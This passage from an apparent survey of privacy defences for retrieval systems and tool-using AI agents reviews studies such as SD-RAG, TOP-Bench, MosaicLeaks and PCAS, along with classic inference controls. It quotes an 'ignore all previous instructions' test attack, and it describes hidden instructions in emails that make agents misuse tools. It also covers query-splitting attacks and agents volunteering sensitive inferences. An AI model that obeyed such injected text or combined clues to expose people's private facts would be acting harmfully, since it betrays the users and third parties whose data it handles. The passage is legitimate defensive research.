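These designs protect a user's own data from outsiders. A company that lets people query its documents may instead need to protect its data from the user. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) lets the company write rules in ordinary language, such as "hide the names of patients", and applies them to the retrieved text before the answering model reads it.

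When documents enter the store, the system attaches each rule to the passages whose embeddings are most similar to it. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the matching passages, joins them into one text and selects the most relevant of their attached rules. A language model then applies these rules, either by replacing the sensitive words with placeholders or by rewriting the text. This model never receives the question, so a user can't instruct it to ignore the rules. The answering model receives the question and the censored text, but not the original passages.

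Al Masoud and colleagues compared this with putting the rules, the full text and the question in one prompt. They tested two small models on 20 synthetic articles. The privacy score is the share of applicable rules that an answer obeyed, and completeness measures how much of the harmless information it contained.

| Method | Privacy | Privacy under attack | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one prompt | 50% | 20% | 69% |
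| Rewrite first | 73% | 59% | 62% |
| Replace words first | 83% | 78% | 60% |

The attack was an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and print the full context. Censoring the text first made the attack much less effective because it removed most of the secrets. But the answers broke about one rule in six even without an attack, so the censoring model evidently misses some of what it should remove.

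Cutting the context down also doesn't prevent inference. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a police database with a rule to hide the names of people who committed minor offences. A user who knows that the database contains only one John Doe asks which offence John Doe committed. The system finds his record, removes the name and answers that a man didn't pay for his parking spot. The user now knows that the man was John Doe, because the question selected his record. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) masked the names in interview transcripts whose speakers had previously been identifiable, and at least one AI agent with web search still identified the speaker in 85.3% of a sample.

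The system also treats each rule independently, so it doesn't apply a rule that another one implies unless somebody has written it down. A rule to hide employees' illnesses therefore wouldn't also hide taxi addresses. The system probably wouldn't even apply it to Dana's claims, because a list of dates and fares doesn't resemble a sentence about illness.

More thorough censoring also removes a lot of harmless information. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested 11 models on 514 emails and essays, and counted a fact as removed only if another model could no longer infer it from the text. Deleting sensitive words removed 36–52% of the sensitive facts and kept 73–85% of the harmless ones. The most thorough method, in which GPT-5-mini rewrote each text twice, removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones.

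### When one passage mixes public and confidential facts

*Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) argues that cutting text before the model reads it is the wrong approach for many companies. A single report may contain public sales figures, internal targets and plans to buy a competitor. Withholding the report to protect the plans also denies an analyst the sales figures. Splitting millions of documents finely enough to avoid this would be impractical, and it wouldn't stop the model from combining the permitted pieces.

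Graded disclosure is a proposed method in which the model reads everything and adjusts its answer to the user's role. If asked about the last quarter, it would describe the sales trend to an analyst and add profit targets and acquisition plans for an executive. Training used reinforcement learning, with rewards for giving each role a suitable level of detail and penalties for revealing forbidden facts, even paraphrased or rounded.

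On synthetic company records with four roles, Qwen-2.5-14B revealed at least one forbidden fact in 46.5% of answers with instructions alone, and in 6.3% after training. Its answers also became more accurate. The rates for two other models fell to 14.8% and 16.6%. Results on medical records were less consistent. Qwen-2.5-14B's rate fell from 58.1% to 9.7%, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 45.2% to 38.4%. These averages include roles with full access, which can hardly leak anything, so the rates for the most restricted roles may be higher.

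A leak rate of 6.3% might be acceptable for sales targets, but it is too high for a diagnosis. The forbidden facts also remain in the context, and Srivastav and colleagues leave attacks through the prompt to other defences. It seems sensible to remove what a role never needs and use graded disclosure where the role may know the gist but not the details.

Graded disclosure could in principle prevent inference, because the model has access to the facts its answer would give away. But Srivastav and colleagues designed their records so that nobody can infer the more sensitive facts from the less sensitive ones. Their results therefore don't show whether a trained model would detect that a taxi address reveals an illness.

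### What the minimiser has to see and foresee

Except for graded disclosure, all these methods rely on a component that reads more than the main model does. A minimiser that reads Dana's leave records, her claims and the directory can itself infer that she is ill. It can't state that conclusion if it can only copy or delete fields, but it might turn the address into "medical travel" if it can rewrite text or invent placeholders. The company also has to protect the minimiser's logs, because they may record why it withheld the address.

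Limiting the context to what the task needs protects nobody if the task is to make the cross-domain inference. AirGapAgent relies on the user's description of the task, which makes sense when the data belongs to the user. But here the data is about Dana, and the records most relevant to the manager's question are the ones that expose her. Asking the user to approve extra details also fails, because the manager would be approving their own request. In a company, a request for more details should go to Dana or to someone responsible for her data.

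The minimiser must also check what the remaining details imply together. AirGapAgent's instructions go through the user's details one by one, and Minim scores each element of the screen separately. Both can pass every item in a revealing set, as can access control that checks each document separately. For example, a date, a fare and a street address would each get a low score. For this reason, Seeam and colleagues make it a design goal to assess together everything that goes to the cloud.

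The minimiser can check the whole set without testing every combination, because anyone who can infer something from part of the set can also infer it from all of it. It could ask another model what the whole set reveals about Dana's health, much as Zhou and colleagues tested whether their hidden details could be recovered. If the other model guesses correctly, the minimiser removes something and tries again.

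But the result depends on what the reader already knows. Zhou and colleagues' attackers had only the text, whereas Dana's manager knows her schedule and may have met her at the clinic's bus stop. An agent with web search can fill other gaps, and Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes link clues to a real person even when not asked to identify anyone. A realistic test would therefore need the reader's tools and background knowledge, and the company can only guess at that knowledge.

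Several small selections can also reveal more together than they do separately. *PlanTwin* (2026), which hides a user's real data from a planning model in the cloud, warns that a planner that can do very little with each request has to make more requests and learns more in total. Yu and colleagues don't address this problem in Minim. If a minimiser judges each request separately, it could give the manager's assistant the dates of Dana's taxi rides in response to a request on Monday and the district in response to another on Wednesday, and find both selections harmless without considering what they reveal together.

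## Restricting which tools an agent can use together

Judging each request separately is even riskier when an agent decides what to request. An assistant trying only to explain Dana's absences can choose its own searches and connect the absences to the clinic, even if her manager never asks about her health. The company may have approved every tool the assistant uses without anyone approving the inference about Dana's health.

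Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, explain why filtering a model's final answer is no longer enough. An agent reads many kinds of sources, and sensitive data passes through its queries, tool requests and notes long before it answers. Its memory can carry data from one session to another, and it often has wider permissions than any one task requires. Every protection also makes the agent somewhat less useful. Of the protections they survey, only information-flow control, which labels data and tracks the labels as the agent combines sources, covers both inference from combined sources and inference across sessions. Restricting tools is cruder and mainly addresses the excess permissions.

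### A benchmark built backwards from the secret

Qiao and colleagues call the problem tools orchestration privacy risk: an agent can combine tool results into a sensitive conclusion that the user's task doesn't require. Nobody is attacking the system, and every tool works as intended. To measure the risk, they created TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 invented tasks, and built each one in reverse:

1. Choose a sensitive conclusion, using a list of 356 kinds drawn from laws, regulations and policies.
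2. Split it into two to five clues, each too weak to support the conclusion alone.
3. Put each clue in the result of a different tool, together with something the task will need.
4. Add unrelated tools until there are six.
5. Write a harmless request that requires every tool with a clue.
6. Have language models check that no single result supports the conclusion and that the clues together do.

The agent sees the request and descriptions of the six tools, and chooses which to use. It then gets stored results from those tools and writes its answer. In one task, the agent must check whether an anonymised record matches an identity check for a background review. GPT-5.4 reported that they matched. Qwen3-32B chose the same two tools and also completed the task, but added that a marker in the record referred to custody and a court outcome.

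All six agents completed nearly every task and disclosed the secret in most of them:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Secrets disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 97.2% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 98.8% | 87.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.7% | 90.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2% | 86.4% |
| Average | 98.0% | 88.6% |

These agents ran with reasoning off. Turning it on in four of them lowered average disclosure from 89.4% to 81.4%. However, the visible reasoning disclosed the secret in 82.4% of runs, including 11.0% where the answer didn't, so an application that shows users the reasoning would leak more.

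The tasks are designed to create this risk, so the rates don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. The model that judged disclosure was given only the secret and the answer, and its judgments didn't account for who would read the answer. Some of the secrets also seem minor. In one example, the agent looks up a code in a legend and concludes that a person has "packet addressing signals in a network communication trace". Revealing that is far less serious than revealing an illness, but disclosure was just as common in the health tasks, at 90.2%.

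### When the task and the secret need the same tools

For each task, Qiao and colleagues define *E* as the smallest set of tool results that the agent needs both to complete the task and to infer the secret *S*. They call its size the compositional tool depth:

$$\mathrm{CTD}(S) = |E|$$

The tasks are split evenly among depths two, three, four and five. Disclosure rose from 78.7% at depth two to 93.4% at depth five. This is a little surprising, because the agent has to combine more clues at greater depths. One possible explanation is that a task with five sources requires a more detailed answer, which gives the agent more chances to include the secret.

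Under the definition, the task and the secret require the same set of tool results, so a rule against combining those results would block the task as well as the disclosure. Removing unnecessary tools doesn't help much either. When Qiao and colleagues gave two models only the essential tools, average disclosure was 85.5%, compared with 85.9% when all six were available. It was also 85.5% when the models opened one tool at a time.

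Changing the model's behaviour worked somewhat better. With reasoning off, three different privacy instructions reduced average disclosure only from 89.4% to between 86.7% and 88.0%. With reasoning on, an instruction to report only what the task required reduced it from 81.4% to 69.8%, but completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%.

Qiao and colleagues also developed a training method, TOP-Align, and tested it on Qwen3-32B. They first trained the model on 1,500 answers that completed a task without revealing the secret. They then used 1,800 pairs of good and bad answers. The bad answers revealed the secret, gave unnecessary private details or refused a task that could have been done safely. On 500 separate tasks, the trained model still disclosed 64.8% of the secrets, down from 78.4% before training. Its completion rate fell slightly, from 98.8% to 97.4%.

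### Choosing tools for each task and each step

A company can give the agent a list of tools for each task. An agent that schedules meetings might get the calendar and the leave records, but not the expense claims. The surrounding software enforces the list and, as with purpose filters, has to set it before the agent starts.

A list for the whole task still makes every tool available from the beginning, including those needed only at the end. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose choosing the available tools again at each step. Each tool has a description of what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what approval it requires. The software looks for a chain of tools that leads from what the agent has already established to the goal, with a penalty for risky tools. It then offers only the next tools in the chain, and leaves out any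 risky tool that lacks approval:

$$V_t = \{\, i \in F_t : \rho_i = \text{low} \ \text{ or } \ \alpha_i \subseteq s_t \,\}$$

Here $F_t$ is the set of next tools, $\rho_i$ is the risk of tool *i*, $\alpha_i$ is the approval it requires and $s_t$ is everything established so far. For example, an agent replying to an email can search, read and draft, but the send tool appears only after the system has a confirmed recipient.

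Iyer and Suresh Babu tested this with 100 tools and 182 tasks. In some runs, an email or file contained a hidden instruction to misuse a tool, for example by deleting or forwarding something. A simulated agent obeyed every such instruction if the tool was available.

| Tools offered | Risky tools available per step | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
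| Any tool that can run now | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next tools in the chain, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| Next tools in the chain, with approvals | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five methods, so the restriction did not reduce task completion in this test. Seven real language models gave the same result, with successful attacks falling from 25% to 0%. The approval steps made the models process about 17% more text. However, the method is sensitive to its settings. When the penalty for risk was too low, the software looked for the shortest route, even an unapproved one, and blocked half the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool.

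No attacks succeeded because, by design, an agent can't use a tool that the software doesn't offer. This protection also depends on approvals being genuine. When attackers could forge approvals, 25% of attacks succeeded.

This study measures unauthorised actions and doesn't test inference. Its risk levels wouldn't help Dana, because tools that only read information count as low risk and need no approval. An agent could therefore open her leave records, claims and the directory if they were all on the chain. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that their risk levels don't account for tools that may be harmless alone but dangerous in combination.

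Offering only the next tool can still help when a task has a clear goal that doesn't require all three sources, such as "find a time when everyone can meet". A task like "find out why Dana is absent" is too open-ended for the software to determine which tools are unnecessary. Results also stay in the context after each step, so the software would have to remove them, as well as the earlier tools, to prevent the agent from combining them.

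### Forbidding a combination

A company can also ban a particular combination of tools. Suppose it removes the addresses from expense claims, so each of Dana's claims shows only a fare and a ride number. The taxi company's booking records list the ride numbers, fares and addresses, but no names. The directory lists what is at each address.

An agent now needs three tools to find the clinic. The claims connect Dana to a ride, the bookings connect the ride to an address, and the directory identifies the address as a clinic. The company therefore bans agents from using all three in one task.

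| Task | Tools it needs | What happens under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Check that Dana claimed the right fares | Claims, bookings | The agent can do it without opening the directory |
| Count taxi rides to each company office | Bookings, directory | The agent can do it without learning who took them |
| Check that Dana's rides were to business addresses | Claims, bookings, directory | The agent can't do it |

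Let *T* be the set of tools a task needs and *M* the set that the inference needs. A ban on opening all of *M* leaves the task possible only if

$$M \not\subseteq T$$

In the fare check, *T* has two tools and *M* has three, so the ban can block *M* and still allow *T*. In the last task, the two sets are the same, so no ban on combinations can help. The company would have to change what the tools return, for example by using the yes-or-no address check described earlier. The two sets are also the same in every TOP-Bench task, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a ban would work on tasks like the fare check.

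The ban can fail even on the fare check, because *M* shrinks to the two tools the task needs if the model already knows the clinic's address. The ban also has to cover any other tool that can identify an address, such as a web search.

The order in which the agent opens tools also matters. If it starts the fare check by opening the claims and the directory, the software has to block the bookings, and a permitted task fails. Giving the agent only the claims and bookings from the start avoids this. However, a manager can still split the search between two tasks.

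A simpler rule would limit every task to two tools. It would protect Dana in the same cases but would also block every harmless task that needs three. Specific bans are more precise but take more work to write. The largest catalogue that Gillespie and Perry tested has 584 tools, which form about 33 million sets of three. Banning combinations of domains would be more practical, since eleven domains form only 165 sets of three, but each ban would block more legitimate tasks.

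### Limiting the details sent to each tool

An agent also discloses information to its tools. A request may go to another company, or create a support ticket that many employees can read. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied these disclosures in *ToolPrivacyBench*, using tables that specify which details each tool may receive. At a clinic, for example, the payment tool may receive a patient's type of insurance and the last digits of a payment card, but not the patient's symptoms.

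Hu and colleagues ran nine agents on 2,150 cases, of which they invented 1,150 and adapted 1,000 from existing tests of tool use. They recorded everything that each tool received and calculated how often an agent sent a detail when it shouldn't have:

$$\text{over-disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{forbidden details sent}}{\text{chances to send a forbidden detail}}$$

In the invented cases, this rate ranged from 16.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 28.6% for GLM 5.1, while task success scores were between 92 and 98 out of 100. In the adapted cases, the rate ranged from 10.2% to 18.8%. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate on the adapted cases and the second-highest task score, so doing the task well evidently didn't require such broad sharing.

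The rate was highest for tickets (51.4%), followed by messages that hand work over to another team (34.8%). More than 80% of the free-text messages, descriptions and work notes that agents wrote contained at least one forbidden detail. In one medical case, GPT-5.5 mostly kept to the limits during the early steps, but then put the patient's symptoms, insurance type and card digits in the summary for an administrative team. Removing the "symptoms" field from the team's form would not have prevented this, because the agent wrote the symptoms in the notes.

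This study measures whether stated facts reach the wrong tool, which is cross-domain leakage rather than inference. The agents never saw the permission tables and the software didn't enforce them, so the results show how often agents overshare, but not how well limits on fields would work.

*ToolMinimize* does test such limits. It intercepts an agent's request to a tool, checks which fields the tool needs, then deletes sensitive details, makes them vaguer, replaces them with invented ones or shortens them. For example, an agent checking the weather near a hospital may try to send the weather service the hospital's full name and address. ToolMinimize reduces the location to "New York, NY".

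Without this protection, 81–88% of requests from three models contained unnecessary private details. A privacy instruction lowered the range to 36–76%. To measure the effect of rewriting requests, the study gives each one a privacy cost:

$$PC = \sum_{j} S_j \times E \times N_j$$

$S_j$ is the sensitivity of private detail *j*, and $N_j$ is 1 if the tool doesn't need that detail and 0 if it does. *E* is higher for tools run by less trusted companies. Across 307 requests from three models, rewriting reduced the cost by 81.2–92.0%.

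All the rewritten requests were valid in form, but only 16 of 20 tasks worked when the researchers ran them on simulated tools. All four failures were map tasks in which ToolMinimize had removed an address the user needed. The reduction in exposure also counts only the details the software detects, and its standard version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

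ToolMinimize mainly measures oversharing. The hospital example does involve an inference, but only from a single detail, the name of a cancer hospital, which suggests why someone is going there. The privacy cost counts each detail separately, so it doesn't reflect that a name and an illness reveal more together. The closest test of combination covered 13 scenarios with several requests each. Private details that appear in more than one request could help an observer link those requests, and rewriting reduced the number of such details from 17 to 5. This should make inference harder, but nobody in the test tried to infer anything. Rewriting also wouldn't protect Dana from her manager, because a directory search requires the taxi address, just as a map search does.

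### Web searches after reading private files

Gurung and colleagues do test inference in MosaicLeaks, where the observer sees only the agent's web searches. Its 1,001 tasks consist of linked questions, each of which uses an earlier answer. An agent solves a task only if it gets every question right.

Instructing agents to avoid searches that might reveal private information had inconsistent effects:

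| Model | Attempts that leaked, without → with the instruction | Tasks solved, without → with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% → 25.5% | 48.7% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.4% → 27.2% | 48.4% → 50.1% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 39.6% → 39.9% | 51.4% → 51.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.9% → 34.8% | 52.4% → 58.3% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 19.1% → 17.9% | 15.2% → 25.6% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 9.7% → 1.9% | 63.6% → 60.8% |

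The instruction worked very well for Gemma but had no effect on StepFun. Where it reduced leakage, it seems to have done so mainly by making the agents search the web less often, not by making them word their searches more carefully.

Training taught a model to word its searches differently. Gurung and colleagues first trained a classifier to estimate how likely a list of searches was to reveal something private. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with rewards for finding the right documents and penalties based on the classifier's estimates:

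$$r_{\text{privacy}} = -\max(c_{\text{direct}},\, c_{\text{mosaic}})$$

The first penalty, $c_{\text{direct}}$, is high if a new batch of searches is revealing by itself. The second, $c_{\text{mosaic}}$, is high if the batch makes the agent's recent searches more revealing as a whole. After training with both penalties, leakage fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, and the share of tasks solved rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. When Gurung and colleagues used only the direct penalty, leakage was 15.1%, so adding the second penalty reduced leakage further.

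The increase in accuracy came from training on the task, not from the privacy penalties. Training without the penalties raised accuracy to 59.3%, about one percentage point higher than training with them, but it also increased leakage. The trained model searched the web more often than the original, with 5.1 searches per task instead of 3.8, but its searches were less specific. It named the company in 16.8% of searches, down from 42.9%, and included a percentage in 5.3%, down from 17.3%.

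A more capable observer could still learn a lot. On 100 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 recovered private information in 14.3% of attempts against the trained model, down from 52.0% against the original. It also worked out what the agent was researching in 75.7% of attempts, which could matter to a company quietly planning an acquisition.

A simple filter reduced the original model's leakage to 11.6% without any training and without reducing its accuracy. The filter deleted the company's name from each search, along with any other names or similar specifics that the agent had already seen in private files. Combined with the training, it reduced leakage to 2.0%, and the agent solved 57.5% of tasks.

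A stricter option is to remove web access once the agent has opened a private file. Its searches then can't leak anything from the files, however capable the observer is. The rule has to last for the whole conversation. Otherwise, a follow-up question could restore web access while the private information was still in the context.

Blocking web searches after an agent has read a private file would make most MosaicLeaks tasks impossible, because 709 of the 1,001 tasks require such a search. Of the other 292, 207 use only private files, 4 use only the web, and 81 have all their web searches first. Even a perfect agent could therefore solve only 29% of the tasks, about half the share that the trained model solved on its test set.

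The loss would probably be much smaller in practice, because Gurung and colleagues chose questions that force an agent to use private information in its searches. They adapted DRBench, an existing set of company research tasks, and changed its design because an agent could do the web and private research independently. On tasks like those, the agent could finish its web searches before opening any private files and lose little.

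The rule prevents tasks in which a private fact determines what to look up. An agent couldn't read a confidential list of the company's software versions and then search the web for their security flaws, or research a supplier named only in a confidential contract. For such tasks, the company would have to accept that even carefully worded searches leak some information, or keep its own searchable copy of the public pages so that no outsider sees the searches.

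## Tracking what has been combined across queries

A rule that lasts for one conversation has no effect on the next. Suppose the company in the clinic example has separated its data so that no task can reach more than one of the three sources. On Monday, Dana's manager asks the scheduling program when she is away and learns that she is off every Tuesday afternoon. On Wednesday, the manager asks the expenses program where her taxis go and gets an address. On Friday, the manager asks a general assistant what is at that address and learns that it is a cancer clinic.

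No context held more than one domain, so every restriction worked as designed. The manager did the combining. A system can only prevent this by checking each new answer against everything it has already told the same person. If $D_i$ is what the answer to question *i* disclosed, a context limit checks each $D_i$ separately, but the manager ends up with

$$H_u = D_1 \cup D_2 \cup \dots \cup D_n$$

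where $H_u$ is the history of user *u*. Lahjouji and Colaco call a disclosure composition if it emerges only from two or more responses, and inference if a single response is enough. The risk grows with the history, much as GPT-5's violations in CIMemories accumulated from task to task. Attackers can also exploit this gap deliberately, and Tallam cites a study in which requests split into harmless-looking parts broke policy 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

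In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and named two main unresolved gaps: limiting aggregation and enforcing rules while an agent is running.

### Two harmless totals and one salary

Database researchers worked on this problem in the 1970s. A statistical database releases totals and averages but no individual records. One obvious protection is to refuse any total that covers fewer than ten people, or everyone except fewer than ten. Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that this usually fails. With a tracker, the user adds enough other people to a forbidden query for the database to answer it, then subtracts the total for those people.

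Suppose Dana is the only lawyer among 40 employees, 20 of whom work on her floor. The database won't total the lawyers' salaries, but it will total the salaries of the 20 people on her floor and of the 19 there who aren't lawyers. Subtracting the second total from the first gives Dana's salary.

Query auditing is a defence against this. The database records every total it has given a user and refuses the next one if the answers together would reveal an individual value. For totals, the test is exact. Write each answered total as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each employee it covers, and stack the rows into a matrix *A*. The answers reveal employee *i*'s salary if some combination of the rows, with weights λ, leaves only that employee:

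$$\lambda^{\top} A = e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is a row with a one for employee *i* and zeros for everyone else. Subtracting the 19-person row from the 20-person row leaves a one only for Dana, so the database would answer whichever question came first and refuse the other.

Ordinary text has no such test, because nobody can write a leave record and a taxi claim as rows of numbers and calculate whether together they reveal an illness. A system that handles documents must therefore check a predefined list of forbidden combinations or ask a model to judge each case.

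### The Brewer-Nash rule

The finance industry had a policy of the first kind, called a "Chinese Wall", before computers enforced it. It keeps an analyst who knows one client's secrets from advising that client's competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this into a formal rule. The rule groups files by company and puts competing companies, such as banks or oil companies, in the same conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open any file, but after opening one company's file can no longer open those of its competitors.

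Let $N(u,r)$ be true if user *u* has already opened file *r*. Let $y_r$ be the company that the file concerns and $x_r$ its conflict class. The user may open file *t* only if

$$\forall r:\ N(u,r) \Rightarrow (\,y_r = y_t \ \text{ or } \ x_r \neq x_t\,)$$

A user can open a new file only if every file they have already opened concerns the same company or belongs to a different conflict class. This prevents anyone from opening files on two companies in the same class.

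An ordinary permission depends on the file and the reader's clearance, but one that accounts for combinations across queries also depends on what the reader has already seen. Brewer and Nash give the example of an analyst who has to take over from a sick colleague. The firm can't tell from a list of clearances whether the analyst has already opened a competitor's file.

To use the rule for Dana, the company has to treat its data sources like competing clients and decide which of them conflict:

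| What conflicts | Effect on the manager's three questions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave records, expense claims and the directory | The answer about leave closes the other two sources | A manager who plans the week can't approve claims |
| Expense claims and the directory | The system answers the questions about leave and taxis but refuses the one about the address | After reading one claim, the manager can't look up any address |
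| For each address, the claims that show it and its directory entry | The same | The manager can't check where a claimed taxi went |

The last option is the least restrictive, but the software has to match every claim to its directory entry, and the manager still loses a check that may be part of approving expenses. The company could give that check to a finance clerk who doesn't manage Dana. Brewer and Nash's policy also requires dividing work among people, since a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class, and sometimes more. If five analysts cover five car makers and all open the same oil company's file, none of them can advise a competing oil company.

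The rule is stricter than necessary when an inference needs three sources. In the version of the example where claims show only a ride number, the manager needs the claims, the taxi company's bookings and the directory. Brewer and Nash's rule would allow only one of the three. If *M* is the set of sources the inference needs, and $H_u$ now stands for the sources the user has received, a looser rule allows source *t* as long as

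$$M \not\subseteq H_u \cup \{t\}$$

This applies the ban on combining tools across everything the user has been told, rather than only within a single task, so the manager could use any two of the three sources. Like the single-task ban, it can't help when a legitimate task needs all of *M*, as in TOP-Bench.

Brewer and Nash insist that a "user" is a human being. If the system kept a separate history for each program, one person could open two competitors' files by using two programs. The same applies to AI agents, so the system has to keep one history for the manager across the scheduling program, the expenses program and the general assistant.

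Restricting what users can read also isn't enough. Suppose one analyst may read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and another may read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first copies Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's file, the second can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore let users write to a company's file only if they can't read unsanitised files (those that still show which company they concern) about any other company. Kessler (1992) observes in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that this leaves a user able to write to only one object, and only early on, and proposes adding new walls as information moves. An assistant that constantly writes summaries and saves memories could hardly work under Brewer and Nash's restriction.

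### Labels that travel with the data

Brewer and Nash's rule for reading records which files somebody has opened. An assistant often gives people an answer derived from several files instead, and may save that answer for later. Information-flow control handles this by labelling data and passing the labels on to whatever the system derives from it. If *z* is derived from $d_1$ to $d_j$, its label is

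$$L(z) = L(d_1) \cup \dots \cup L(d_j)$$

and a user may read *z* only with clearance for every domain in $L(z)$, even if one agent wrote it and another passes it on.

As with the labels on summaries, this doesn't protect a conclusion that is more sensitive than its sources, such as Dana's illness. The problem is even clearer with ranked labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which describes a label system for agents, uses three levels of sensitivity and combines labels by taking the higher one:

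$$x \sqcup y = \max(x, y)$$

Two items at the lowest level always give a result at the lowest level, however much they reveal together.

The company therefore needs a separate rule for the combination:

$$M \subseteq L(z) \ \Rightarrow \ \text{add "health" to } L(z)$$

If *M* contains claims and the directory, an answer that names the clinic would require clearance for health information. A benefits officer might have this clearance, but Dana's manager doesn't. The rule also restricts harmless answers. When the expenses program reports only that a taxi went to an approved business address, its answer comes from the same two sources, so it gets the same label.

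To release such answers, a system needs declassification, a way to remove labels. In *Confuse the Model*, a separate call to a language model receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and approves the output only if its meaning is unrelated to all of those records. This check suits secrets that are stated in a record. In Dana's case, no record states the illness, and any useful answer about her taxis is related to her claims. The model would have to judge what the answer implies, which is the hard part of the problem.

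The original labels may also be wrong. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system whose starting facts have probabilities instead of being treated as certain. The system builds a graph of how the agent derived each result. When an action would send a result across a trust boundary, it uses the graph to calculate how likely that result is to be sensitive. This handles uncertainty about the sources better than a fixed label does, but someone still has to write the rules for which combinations are sensitive.

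### What the PCAS figure measures

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, developed a monitor called PCAS that tracks how information moves through a system of several agents. It records each message, tool request and tool result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events that depend on it. Before an agent acts, PCAS does the following:

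1. It intercepts the proposed action.
2. It follows the arrows backwards to collect everything that the action depends on, including events that involved other agents. This collection is the backward slice.
3. It checks the action and its slice against rules written in a logic language based on Datalog.
4. It allows the action, or blocks it and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.

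The graph shows which earlier events contributed to each action, which a plain list of events doesn't. A rule can therefore block an email because the agent that wrote it had received a summary of a confidential document from another agent.

The same method could enforce a rule on combinations. For a proposed action *a* and a graph *G*, the rule would be

$$\text{block } a \ \text{ if } \ M \subseteq \mathrm{sources}(\mathrm{slice}(a, G))$$

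This would work even if one agent read the claims, another read the directory and a third wrote to the manager. It wouldn't necessarily stop the manager's three separate conversations, because they are linked by the manager's memory and the graph has no arrow for that. The company would have to add one by treating everything the system has told the manager as an input to whatever it tells them next.

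Palumbo and colleagues report that PCAS raised compliance from 48% to 93%. These figures are pass rates on six chosen customer-service tasks, based on 90 runs without the PCAS monitor and 90 with it. No monitored run violated a policy, so the 7% that failed did so for other reasons. Tallam cites the result in discussing aggregation inference, but none of the rules concerned combinations of data, so it is not evidence that PCAS prevents such inference.

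A later version of the paper, which calls the system FORGE, tests many more customer-service tasks and finds smaller gains. Success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. On tasks where the monitor blocked something, the gains were much larger, at 31.1 percentage points for airline and 8.3 for retail. The original six tasks were probably ones where agents often broke the rules.

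That version also shows that the choice of rule matters a great deal. Palumbo and colleagues used the monitor to enforce two policies on an agent that faced hidden instructions in emails and other tool results. The first, from the label-based system Fides, blocks consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted text. The second checks where the details of each action came from, for example whether the user asked for a payment and chose the recipient.

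| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A basic defence only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Basic defence and labels on the whole context | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Basic defence and the origin of each detail | 62.5% | 0.9% |

These attacks tried to take control of the agent, so the test doesn't measure inference, but the same trade-off would apply to a rule that protects Dana. Once an agent has read both her claims and the directory, a rule that considers the whole context would restrict everything it writes afterwards, even on unrelated subjects. A rule that tracks which sources an answer used would restrict less, but it is hard to know which sources a language model used.

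### Limiting the total an agent shares

A system can also keep a running total of what an agent has shared without interpreting the information. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested this on a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted but the user had consented to only a limited amount overall. They ran the task 60 times under each condition, using Qwen3-30B as the agent.

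Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of the 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the user's purpose only reduced this to 20, because each disclosure fitted the purpose. A guard that added up past disclosures prevented all the violations and didn't block any of the 60 harmless control runs. A different agent, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

A running total works well when someone has agreed to share, say, three free slots in their calendar. It is less useful against inference, because two short facts are enough to identify Dana's clinic, while a manager may need hundreds of harmless facts to plan a month. The test covered only single tasks, so it doesn't show how well the guard would work across separate conversations.

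Pandey and colleagues classified six existing mechanisms by what their published designs let them observe. They judged that two, Fides and SAFEFLOW, can track cumulative disclosure, though they didn't run the software. They also proved that a monitor can detect some violations only by comparing separate runs, which none of the six does.

### When no agent holds all the facts

Patil and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about combining facts across queries. Their experiment splits the facts among agents and gives the attacker a correct plan for collecting them. The 119 scenarios cover both sensitive conclusions and harmless ones that also require facts from several agents. Without the harmless ones, an agent could get a perfect score by refusing every question.

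In one scenario, the attacker wants to know who took company-funded flights to Honolulu. It starts with employee numbers and flights, then asks one agent how those employees paid, another for their names and departments, and a third whether a manager approved the trips. Without an effective defence, it identifies an employee in marketing, the voucher she used and the manager who approved the trip.

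The attacker was always Qwen3-32B. Patil and colleagues tested three models as defenders, with six defences:

- The agent reasons step by step about the question, using only its own data.
- It also gets a description of the sensitive combination.
- It gets that description and the attacker's earlier questions.
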